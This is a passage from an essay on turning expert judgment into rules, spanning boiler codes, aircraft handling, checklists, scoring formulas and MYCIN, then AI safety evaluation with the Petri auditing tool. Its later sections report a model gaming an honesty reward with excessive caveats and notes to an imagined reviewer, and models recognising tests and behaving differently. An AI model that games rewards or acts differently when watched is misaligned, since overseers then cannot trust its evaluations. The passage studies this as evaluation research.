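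Inspection did not always prevent boiler explosions. In March 1905, one destroyed the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. An inspector had examined the boiler three months earlier. According to J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015), a manager at Hartford Steam Boiler, which inspected and insured boilers, blamed a defect that was "impossible to discover".

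A second shoe factory exploded in Massachusetts in 1906, and the state passed a boiler law the following year over manufacturers' objections to government interference. The first rules were three pages long. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a committee in 1911 to write a national code and issued it in 1914. According to *Learning from Ignorance* (Thomson, 2013), the code defined basics such as the maximum allowable working pressure, the minimum distance between rows of rivets and the capacity of relief valves. The first edition had 114 small pages. ASME reports that by 2001 the code had more than 16,000 large pages, over 800 volunteers maintained it, and 49 of the 50 states had adopted parts of it as law.

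By about 1970, boiler explosions had almost disappeared in the United States, even though typical pressures had risen from at most 10 atmospheres in the nineteenth century to about 160 in modern power stations. The code was only one cause, and Thomson also credits better steel, reliable welding, new ways to find cracks and a scientific understanding of how metal breaks. Nobody can fully separate these effects, partly because the code was repeatedly updated with new knowledge.

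A comparison with Britain gives some evidence that enforcement mattered. Leveson reports that boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain in 1905 and 383 in the United States, where standards were much looser. The United States had about twice as many people and perhaps more boilers per person, but that is unlikely to explain a 27-fold difference in deaths.

The boiler code never replaced the operator's skill. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors counted 2,087 incidents in North America in 1996, including many minor failures. The National Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997) lists the leading causes over five years as operator error, poor maintenance and low water, a danger steamboat engineers had already recognised in the 1830s.

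### How pilots' feel became a specification

Aircraft handling is a closer parallel to research taste than boiler rules, which mostly concern pressure and strength, properties engineers already knew how to measure. Pilots could often tell after a short flight whether an aircraft was pleasant or dangerous to fly, but designers could not build an aircraft to meet that description. Vincenti's *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) traces how American engineers turned these judgments into specifications between 1918 and 1943.

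At first, aircraft engineers did not agree on how stable an aircraft should be. A stable aircraft tends to return to steady flight after a gust, but too much stability makes it hard to manoeuvre. Invention & Technology's *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?* explains that only a few theorists understood these ideas in the years after 1908, and that designers lacked criteria for measuring stability in flight.

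In 1919, engineers at the Langley laboratory of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the forerunner of NASA, began measuring how far pilots had to move the stick at each speed and how much force it took. In the mid-1930s Edward Warner, who had started this work, wrote a set of handling requirements for a new Douglas airliner. Some concerned the phugoid, a slow rise and fall in height and speed that theorists had studied closely. Another Langley engineer, Hartley Soulé, then measured the phugoid in several aircraft and compared the results with pilots' opinions of how the aircraft handled. He found no relationship. The motion is so slow that pilots correct it almost without noticing.

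Robert Gilruth took over the programme and based his requirements on tests of 16 aircraft, from light planes to the largest bomber then available, as his colleague Hewitt Phillips describes in *Journey in Aeronautical Research*. Gilruth looked for quantities that were easy to measure and reflected something that mattered to the pilot.

One such quantity was force per g. When a pilot pulls out of a dive or turns tightly, the aircraft accelerates at right angles to its path, and engineers express this acceleration in multiples of gravity, or g. If the pilot must pull with 24 pounds of force to add 4 g, the aircraft's force per g is 6 pounds. Manoeuvring exhausts the pilot if the figure is too high, and a careless pull can overload the wings if it is too low. Designers could estimate force per g from their drawings, and test crews could check it in flight. The committee published Gilruth's requirements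 in 1943, and the US military based its own specifications on them.

Nobody can say how many accidents the specifications prevented, because aircraft improved in many other ways at the same time. The specifications also didn't replace pilots' judgment. Manufacturers still employ test pilots, who can notice a problem that no requirement covers.

Researchers could study taste in the same way, by asking experienced colleagues to judge many research proposals, recording measurable features of each, and seeing which features predict the verdicts. Soulé's result suggests that some features that seem important in theory would not matter.

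But pilots' opinions were an unusually good standard. The engineers wanted aircraft that pilots could control easily, so a pilot's opinion after flying one almost directly measured what they wanted. A researcher's confidence that a model is safe is a much less direct measure of its safety. Even with feedback from every flight, the work on flying qualities took about 25 years.

### Skills that did not travel on paper

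In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at the five North American laboratories that had supplied the knowledge. He found nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it.

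Some of the gaps in the written accounts were deliberate. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove that the authors have done the work, but never enough for others to repeat it. Laboratories that wanted to help also left things out, because they did not know which details mattered. One gave others the equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. One laboratory found this machining impossibly difficult, but two others built working lasers without it. One shaped its electrodes roughly with a file, and the other, an American laboratory, used pieces of aluminium banister rail.

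In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes a laser whose circuit diagram showed a wire connecting a large capacitor to the top electrode, but not how long the wire could be. People who had only the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory knew to build a frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

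Two of the scientists Collins interviewed tried to learn to build the laser from someone who had all the details but had never built one, and both failed. This is a problem for any plan to have an AI system interview safety experts and write up what they know. The system could record everything the experts think is important and still miss a crucial detail whose importance they don't recognize.

The written instructions improved. A later article included scale drawings and part numbers, but one American laboratory that read it still phoned the authors first to check the tolerances. Two Canadian firms began to manufacture the laser, and a British laboratory bought one after its own attempt failed. Buying the laser let the laboratory benefit from the builders' skill without learning it, much as a benchmark lets people use its designers' judgment.

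The scientists at least knew whether they had succeeded, because the laser either worked or it didn't. A safety team that copies another group's method for detecting deception has no such check, because a copy with a small mistake may still produce plausible scores.

Western groups took about 20 years to repeat Russian physicists' measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly its vibrations die away. They succeeded only in 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

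A field can also lose skills. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, published for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, the sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi argue that the world could lose the practical skills needed to build nuclear weapons, because new designers acquire judgment by working with experienced ones and seeing whether their predictions hold up in tests. The United States carried out its last nuclear test in 1992, so new designers no longer get that feedback, and the designers who did are retiring. Documents and computer simulations remain, but somebody still has to judge when to trust a simulation.

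This argument is mainly hypothetical, because the laboratories still employ designers and nobody has had to recover the skill from documents alone. People might also regain it faster than they first acquired it. But safety research could face a similar problem. Junior researchers develop judgment partly by running experiments and finding out they were wrong. If AI agents do all the experiments, today's senior researchers can supervise the agents for a while, but few people will learn enough to replace those researchers.

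### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe. The manufacturer had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published his findings in 2009 as *The Nimrod Review*.

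The Nimrod's original design had created the danger decades earlier, and fuel leaks had become so common that they no longer alarmed anyone. The safety case was the best opportunity to discover the problem. It took almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review's finding quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. But about 40% of the hazards remained open or inadequately controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that officials still signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon.

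The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base knew the aircraft best, but none of them had helped write its safety case, and very few knew it existed. The people who did work on it assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to the review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to support that assumption.

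Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen an aircraft produced long documents that gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked that the procedure had been followed, but rarely whether the argument was right. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had published much the same complaints about railway safety cases several years earlier, but the military still repeated the mistakes.

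Haddon-Cave nevertheless considers safety cases invaluable and recommended keeping them. He wanted them to be shorter, and he wanted the armed forces to write them with help from crews and maintainers. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would concentrate on managing risks instead of assuming safety. His inquiry followed a disaster, so it can't show how often safety cases prevent one, and it isn't evidence that they usually fail. The Nimrod safety case does show that a long and expensive document is poor evidence of careful thought, and such a document will be even poorer evidence when an AI system can write one in minutes.

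### What the successes had in common

Four conditions seem to have helped engineers write down their expertise in a way that improved results.

| Case | Frequent, visible failures | Measurable quantity | Stable technology | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat law of 1838 | Yes | None specified | Mostly | Weak | No measurable effect |
| Steamboat law of 1852 | Yes | Test pressure | Mostly | Federal inspectors | Explosions fell faster than the trend |
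| ASME boiler code | Yes | Pressure, rivet spacing, valve capacity | Changed over decades | State laws and insurers | Explosions nearly disappeared, for several reasons |
| Flying qualities | Yes, in test flights | Stick force, force per g | Partly | Military buyers | Usable specifications, effect on accidents unknown |
| TEA laser articles | Yes | Important ones unknown | New | None | Nobody succeeded from articles alone |
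| Nimrod safety case | Leaks common but ignored | Partly | Old, with modifications | Sign-off without real scrutiny | Missed the fatal hazard |

Researchers can collect thousands of examples of AI models lying or cheating on tasks, and rules for preventing these small failures could grow much as the boiler code did. But researchers need to learn how to prevent the worst disasters before any happen. Leveson raised the same concern about computers that control dangerous systems, where even a few accidents could be disastrous. She argued that engineers needed to study the causes of accidents scientifically, because learning by trial and error is slow.

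The Franklin Institute studied boiler explosions by deliberately blowing up boilers in a quarry. AI researchers do something similar when they train models to misbehave and then test whether their methods detect it. The Institute tested real boilers, but a model that researchers have trained to deceive may behave differently from one that learned deception in ordinary training.

Measurement is the condition that AI safety is furthest from meeting. The 1852 pressure test was effective because it subjected boilers to one and a half times their working pressure, so a boiler that passed would probably survive normal use. Honesty tests that give a model strong reasons to lie follow the same idea, but nobody knows how to measure whether a temptation is one and a half times as strong as any the model will meet in use. Unlike a boiler, a language model can also sometimes recognise a test and behave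 differently.

AI also changes faster than steam or aircraft technology did. Steamboat engines had settled into a standard design by the end of the 1830s, so what people learned about one boat applied to the next. The ASME committee took three years to write its first code, and AI developers now replace their models several times in a period that long. Rules about how particular models behave will probably become outdated, but rules about sound experiments, such as using a proper comparison group, should still apply.

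People can also abandon rules that still apply when they adopt new technology. Leveson describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose designers replaced the standard hardware safety devices with software checks because they trusted the computer. Several patients received massive overdoses, some of them fatal, before the company put hardware devices back.

Enforcement may be the easiest condition to create, since a government can require safety assessments by law, but it depends on measurement. The inspectors of 1838 were legally required to inspect boilers but had no test to apply, so many approved whatever they saw. Independent assessors of AI systems could end up in the same position, especially if the developers pay them.

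By these standards, people should be able to codify good experimental practice and checks for known kinds of misbehaviour. Rules for judging whether a new kind of system is safe enough will be much harder to write, because that judgment meets almost none of the standards.

### The attempts that history leaves out

These conditions come from a handful of cases, and the boiler code and flying qualities are famous partly because they worked. The historical record was also one-sided. In *Risk and the American Engineering Profession* (1987), the historian Eugene Ferguson remarks that he knew of only one history of codes and standards that was critical instead of promotional or ceremonial.

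Failed attempts are less well known. After the 1852 steamboat law, for example, the US Treasury introduced a safety device called the Evans guard. In *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, Bernhardt (2008) presents it as a failure of scientific technology that working engineers rejected. Other attempts may have left no trace, so we can't tell from the successes how often experts manage to write down what they know, and the rate could be low.

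Hindsight can also make the successes look easier than they were. In 1918 nobody had defined force per g, which now seems an obvious thing to measure, and a reasonable observer might have said that a pilot's feel could not be measured. So the lack of a good measure of research taste today is only weak evidence that nobody will find one.

Older engineering fields took worryingly long to write down their expertise. About 50 years passed between the first high-pressure engines and an effective steamboat law, and another 60 before the United States had a national code for factory boilers. Much of the delay came from manufacturers who resisted the rules and governments that were slow to impose them. AI agents could greatly speed up the measuring and drafting, but that would not necessarily overcome this resistance or make governments act sooner.

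## Trials of checklists, scoring rules and expert systems

Engineering history rarely shows how much a written rule achieved, because so much else changed over the same decades. Researchers in medicine and psychology have measured this more directly by comparing results before and after people adopted a rule, or by comparing an expert's judgments with a formula's results on the same cases.

### The surgical checklist

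In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. Surgical teams paused before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the room. They confirmed aloud that they had the right patient, had given antibiotics and had counted the sponges, and they introduced themselves by name and role. The teams already had the knowledge that most of these steps required.

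The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

The checklist seems to have worked in different ways at different hospitals. The researchers tracked six of its steps, such as giving antibiotics in the hour before the first cut. At one poorer hospital, correct use of antibiotics rose from 30% to 96% of operations, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The written step probably explains most of that improvement. One of the richer hospitals already carried out all six steps for 94% of patients and continued at the same rate, but its complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Something else must have helped there, perhaps the team briefings, which nobody measured, or extra care by staff who knew they were being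 studied.

In 2010 Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared outcomes at 101 hospitals during three months before adoption and three months after, covering more than 200,000 operations. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

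These figures rule out a benefit in Ontario as large as the one in the eight hospitals, but they are consistent with a modest one. The confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% decrease to a 3% increase. If the whole difference in death rates was real, about 60 fewer people died in those three months.

Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations, but Ontario did not require team training. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted the reported figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues themselves cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. In a Longwoods article, supporters of the checklist, one of whom had helped introduce it across Canada, objected to the Ontario study's method and feared that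 the study would harm patients.

Other results are mixed but mostly favourable. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes two randomised trials, one with 700 patients in India and one with 4,475 in Norway. In the Norwegian trial, surgical specialties adopted the checklist in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a more recent review, associates Scotland's programme with a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths, though a national trend also reflects any other improvements in surgery. The checklist probably helps when teams actually use it, but a legal duty to report its use does not guarantee that they do.

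A checklist for AI experiments would help prevent mistakes that researchers know about but still make. Before trusting a measured drop in deception, a team could confirm that it has a comparison group, that the model grading the results didn't also supply the training reward, and that no file name reveals to the model that it is being tested. A checklist would help much less in choosing a proxy for honesty, because nobody knows the right answer well enough to list it.

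Testing such a checklist would be harder than testing the surgical one. A laboratory would need about 800 experiments with the checklist and 800 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of serious flaws from 11% to 7%. AI agents could run that many, but someone would still have to work out which were flawed, and a flawed experiment can look just like a good one. Hospitals, by contrast, record when a patient needs a second operation.

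### The list or the culture

Intensive care units often give drugs through a catheter, a tube that ends in a large vein near the heart, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes a programme that promoted five precautions in 103 units, nearly all in Michigan. The precautions included washing hands, cleaning the skin with a particular disinfectant and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. After 16 to 18 months, the average infection rate had fallen from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days (one patient with a catheter for one day). The median fell from 2.7 to zero, so at least half the units reported no infections in a typical three-month period.

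The units used the simple checklist that the press credited, but they also put all the supplies on a single cart and told staff to stop any colleague who skipped a precaution, except in an emergency. Every unit received regular reports on its infection rate and took part in a wider programme to improve its safety culture. Pronovost and colleagues could not say how much each part contributed, and they lacked the staff to observe whether doctors followed the checklist.

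Pronovost later joined three colleagues in arguing against the popular account of the Michigan programme. *Reality check for checklists* (Bosk, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, 2009) describes the programme as a complex effort to change culture and organisation. Their answer to what a simple checklist can achieve is "on its own, not much", as quoted by Nichols in a piece of the same title. They worried that hospitals would hand out checklists and consider the problem solved.

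*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) looked at what else had mattered. Many intensive care staff had regarded these infections as unavoidable. At workshops for up to 500 people, the programme's leaders told the story of Josie King, an 18-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also showed how much infection rates differed between units, which made it hard to keep believing that the infections were unavoidable. Over time, the participants took over most of the agenda and taught one another how to deal with reluctant colleagues.

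Several of these features were missing from the written protocol. The leaders developed them along the way, and in some cases recognised their importance only after talking to sociologists. Anyone who copied the protocol would have missed them, much as laser builders who worked from published articles missed the length of a wire. But this explanation is an informed theory rather than a test, because it was proposed after the event and two of its five authors had run the programme.

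England then tried to reproduce the programme in more than 200 intensive care units. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) examines how that went. The English units finished with 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, almost the same as Michigan. But the units had joined in stages, and those still waiting to join were improving just as fast as those taking part. The researchers spent about 910 hours observing units. Of the 17 participating units they visited, one transformed its practices and culture, five stepped up existing efforts, and 11 changed little. Many staff saw the programme as another order from the government.

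The English results don't fully support either side of the argument. The programme had little measurable effect, which supports the view that a copied checklist achieves little without the culture around it. Yet infections fell to Michigan's level even though few English units developed that culture. The government had already been promoting the same precautions for two years, and had run other infection-control campaigns for longer. Most likely, the precautions themselves prevent infections, and an enthusiastic professional network is one of several ways to get people to follow them.

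Safety teams could borrow some of the Michigan methods, such as letting a junior researcher halt a study when someone skips an agreed check. The regular reports would be harder to copy, because Michigan relied on a national definition of a catheter infection and on infection-control staff who counted infections but did not work for the units. Pronovost and colleagues write that most other patient-safety problems have nothing similar. An AI company would need an agreed definition of a misleading result and someone outside the research team to count such results.

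### Formulas that beat experts

A checklist leaves the final judgment to the expert, while a scoring rule replaces that judgment. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways to make a prediction from the same facts. In the clinical method, a person thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, while in the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation combines them. The psychologist Paul Meehl had compared the two methods in a 1954 book, using about 20 studies of outcomes such as success in training or return to prison. The clinical method did better in at most one of those studies.

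Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, repeated the comparison with 136 studies of human health and behaviour. The mechanical method was about 10% more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinical method did substantially better in 6–16%. In the rest they were about equal. So replacing an expert with a formula usually improves accuracy slightly or not at all, but the formula can be reused at almost no cost.

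Such formulas can be very crude. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared human judges with two kinds of formula. One imitated the judge, using weights chosen to best reproduce that judge's own predictions. The other put every variable on the same scale and added them with equal weights. The table gives the correlation between each set of predictions and the actual outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

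| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula imitating the judges | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a psychiatric patient was psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| How highly professors would later rate graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

It may seem strange that a formula can beat the person it imitates. The reason is that people are inconsistent. They get tired, or one vivid detail distracts them, and they may judge the same file differently on Monday and Friday. The formula keeps the judge's usual policy and drops these variations. If the variations have nothing to do with the outcome, then

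judge's accuracy = formula's accuracy × agreement between judge and formula,

with all three measured as correlations. Suppose the formula's predictions correlate 0.50 with the outcome and 0.70 with the judge's own predictions. The judge's correlation with the outcome will then be only 0.35.

The formula also reproduces the judge's consistent mistakes, such as a reviewer's habit of overrating confident writing. This is probably part of why equal weights did better than imitating the judge in all three cases, since equal weights don't depend on the judge's views about which variables matter most.

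Equal weights work because the exact weights often make little difference. If two variables correlate 0.5, an equally weighted score will correlate 0.98 with one in which the first variable counts twice as much, so the two scores will rank people in nearly the same order. Weights matter more when the variables are negatively correlated.

People still have to decide which variables to include and whether each counts for or against. Dawes thought experts were good at this and much worse at combining the information. People often have to supply the value of each variable too. For example, a formula can add points for a sound control group, but somebody has to read the paper and decide whether the control group is sound.

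Formulas also can't account for rare facts that nobody thought to include. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. But people who may overrule a formula tend to find too many such exceptions, which can easily make their predictions less accurate overall.

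The row on graduate students closely resembles the choice safety organisations often face about whom to hire or admit to a fellowship. A sum of three things (grades, test scores and the quality of the applicant's previous university) predicted professors' later ratings much better than an admissions committee that had read the full applications. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the committee, because only students it had admitted could receive a rating, and they had all impressed it. Even so, an organisation that has kept its old applications could run the same comparison in an afternoon.

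A scoring rule could also help decide which of thousands of transcripts a person should read, or which surprising results to repeat first. Both tasks come up often, and the right answer eventually becomes known. Neither is true of deciding whether an entirely new kind of model is safe, and there the most important fact may be a rare one that the rule leaves out.

Most people in these studies were also not trying to raise their scores. Psychiatric patients, for example, did not know which answers the formula counted. An AI agent trained to score well on a research formula would learn which variables raise its score, and those variables could then stop predicting good research.

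The results also suggest that a model trained to copy an expert may become more accurate than the expert, because training on many verdicts averages out the expert's inconsistencies, as fitting a formula does. But the model will still reproduce the expert's consistent mistakes.

### MYCIN

Programmers can also ask an expert to explain their reasoning and write it down as rules, instead of fitting a formula to the expert's verdicts. Computer scientists and doctors at Stanford University did this in the 1970s with MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. One of its several hundred rules was that if bacteria keep a violet stain, are round and grow in chains, they are streptococci with a certainty of 0.7. MYCIN prompted the doctor for information, chained its rules together, and could list the rules behind its advice.

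Victor Yu and colleagues tested the expert system MYCIN in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979). They took ten difficult cases of meningitis and collected treatment plans from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, three less experienced people (one of them a medical student) and the doctors who had treated the patients. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged each plan without knowing its source or that a computer had written one of them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's plans acceptable, compared with between 42.5% and 62.5% of each Stanford specialist's plans. MYCIN also never failed to cover a treatable organism.

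With eight judges and ten cases, each source received 80 ratings, so MYCIN beat the best specialist by two ratings. That margin is too small to show that MYCIN was better, but the result is good evidence that it was about as good on cases of this kind. The ratings also show how much specialists disagree. The judges, who did not know whose work they were reading, rejected between 37.5% and 57.5% of the plans by recognised experts. They might have held MYCIN to a stricter standard if they had known which plan came from the computer.

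This test is closer to safety research than the checklist trials are, because it relied mostly on expert opinion rather than on how many patients recovered. A laboratory could copy the design by asking experts to rate research plans or safety reviews without telling them whether a person or a model wrote each one. The ratings would show whether the model's work is as acceptable to them as an expert's, but not whether either is correct.

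Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. A consultation could take half an hour or more, because the doctor had to type the answers into a computer that wasn't connected to the hospital's records. It covered only a few kinds of infection, and nobody knew who would be responsible if its advice harmed a patient. Current AI models can read ordinary notes and answer in seconds on almost any subject, which removes the first two obstacles. Responsibility is still unresolved, and it would be at least as hard to assign if a model helped to approve a dangerous system.

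The rules also took a lot of work to write. The specialists could not just recite the rules, so the team worked through real cases with them, ran the program, asked what was wrong with its answer, and added or changed rules until it improved. Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of expert-system research at Stanford, called this work the bottleneck of the approach. Medicine supplied a steady stream of cases whose answers the specialists mostly trusted, but there would be fewer such cases for correcting rules about how to interpret an AI model's behaviour.

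### What experts leave out

Other researchers have measured how much experts omit when they explain their work. They use cognitive task analysis, a structured interview method similar to the questioning of the neonatal nurses. The interviewer goes through a procedure with the expert and asks at each step what the expert noticed, what else they could have done and what would have changed their mind. The interviewer then drafts a write-up, which the expert corrects.

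For *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Richard Clark and colleagues asked ten trauma surgeons how to place an emergency shunt, a tube that keeps blood flowing through a damaged artery in the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, five described it with surgical instruments and visual aids in front of them, and one went through a cognitive task analysis. The four who relied on memory left out nearly 70% of the decision steps, the points where a surgeon has to choose what to do next. Handling the instruments helped the second group remember more of the steps.

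The standard of completeness came from the single structured interview, which an eleventh surgeon checked. Some of the "missing" steps may therefore be one surgeon's habits rather than decisions every surgeon must make. But a later study had a similar result. Maura Sullivan and colleagues (2014) recorded three surgeons teaching an emergency operation to open a patient's airway. The surgeons omitted about half of the actions and 73% of the decisions, although the procedure had only five decisions.

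Experts seem to leave out decisions more often than actions, probably because actions are visible and practised decisions no longer feel like decisions. A safety researcher asked to describe an experiment would mention training the model and scoring the answers, but might forget to say that they glanced at the shortest transcripts first or that they would have distrusted a larger effect. A guide based on that description alone would look complete to its author even if it left out these decisions.

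Structured interviews can recover enough of this knowledge to help beginners. George Velmahos and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned 26 new surgical trainees to either the usual teaching on inserting central catheters or a course based on a cognitive task analysis. The trainees who took the course did better than the others on a written test and when they later inserted catheters in patients.

Placing a shunt or a catheter has a known goal, and the surgeon soon finds out whether blood is flowing. The closest equivalents in safety research are debugging a training run and searching for artefacts. A laboratory could give half of its new researchers a guide drawn from structured interviews, plant artefacts in a set of finished experiments, and count how many each group finds. The trial would cover only the kinds of artefact that somebody already knows how to plant.

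## What AI safety has already turned into guides, tools and procedures

AI safety researchers and companies have already begun writing down what they know, without waiting for trials like these. Some of this knowledge is now in tools that run with a single command and take little skill to use. Other products of this work, such as a company's procedure for judging a new model, are mostly instructions for experts, and fellowships rely least on written material.

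### Benchmarks

Benchmarks are the most mechanical of these. Anthropic had its model Claude train other models to correct ten kinds of alignment failure, and could typically measure each kind with three to five public benchmarks. It used ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench and PrivacyLens for privacy violations. Other public tests measure deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

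Users still need to know enough to judge whether a benchmark suits their question and what to conclude when two benchmarks give conflicting results. Anthropic adds that some failures are too rare or too recent for anyone to have built a benchmark for them. A fixed set of questions is also a poor way to find misbehaviour that nobody thought to ask about or that emerges only in a long conversation.

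### A Petri audit, step by step

Petri is a tool that uses one AI model to test another in invented situations. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute relies heavily on it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the results as neutral.

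To start an audit, a researcher picks a seed, which is a short instruction in plain English, and three models: an auditor to run the test, a target to undergo it and a judge to score it. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's manual, includes an example seed about sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode.

The auditor makes up everything the seed leaves open. It invents the user, writes the target's background instructions and sends the first message. If the target tries to use a tool, such as a database, the auditor makes up the tool's response. If the target refuses, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach.

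The judge then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, citing the messages that justify each score. The dimensions include whether the target was sycophantic without prompting and whether it realised it was in a test. The researcher gets a table of scores and can open any transcript. Running all the seeds takes a few hours, whereas a team working by hand would have to build every scenario and read every conversation.

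A user who accepts the standard settings also accepts several of the designers' judgments.

| Choice | Standard setting | What it means for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | More than 170 built-in seeds | Average scores depend on how many seeds tempt the target |
| Length | At most 30 turns | Misbehaviour that develops slowly may never appear |
| Second attempts | The auditor may rewind | Scores reflect persistent pressure more than ordinary use |
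| Realism filter | Off | The target may see more clues that it is in a test |
| Scoring | 38 dimensions | The judge may overlook behaviour that fits none of them |

Users can change all of these, but they need to know enough to see why they might want to. The choice of scenarios is the easiest to overlook. The library had 111 seed scenarios until Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more. If a model deceived the user in 18 of the original scenarios and in none of the new ones, its deception rate would fall from 16% to 10% without any change in the model. Anthropic therefore advises users to compare models with one another and to read little into the absolute scores.

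### When the score improves and the model doesn't

A score can also improve because the model has learned to satisfy the measure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. The model kept earning a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. It had also started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Judged by the reward alone, the training would have looked like progress, but Anthropic discarded three days of it and changed the tasks.

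To make their scenarios more realistic, the Petri developers moved the opportunities for misbehaviour to later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material. Several models then scored lower on unprompted initiative, which means taking drastic action that nobody asked for. The developers read the transcripts and concluded that the scores had probably fallen because some models missed the opportunities. Anyone who looked only at the average scores might have concluded that realistic scenarios lead to better behaviour.

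The developers wanted more realism because models that recognise a test may behave better during it. Some clues are easy to remove, such as a user who doesn't talk like a real person or a tool that gives inconsistent answers. Suddenly giving a model unusual authority and a secret about its employer can also suggest a test, but the scenario needs these elements to create the temptation it measures. The developers rewrote the seeds and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced signs of test awareness by a median of 47%.

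So about half of the test awareness remained, and the developers could count only cases where a model mentioned the test in its reasoning. They expect unstated awareness to have fallen too, but have no firm evidence of how much. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, its main disagreement was that test awareness might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment.

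Tests also become outdated. Petri's auditor could once write the opening words of the target's reply, but many leading models no longer allow this, so the feature is now off by default. A more serious problem is that an outdated test is hard to tell from a better model. If a new model never misbehaves in some scenario, it may be safer than its predecessors, or the scenario may no longer be able to elicit misbehaviour. The Petri developers suggest also trying each new seed on older models that misbehave more readily, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This shows whether the seed can elicit the behaviour at all, but not whether it would do so in a more capable model that did have bad intentions.

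### The tests that reached the internet

Failures of this kind are hard to put on a checklist. An open internet connection should be easy to include, but in 2026 several cybersecurity tests turned out to have one by mistake.

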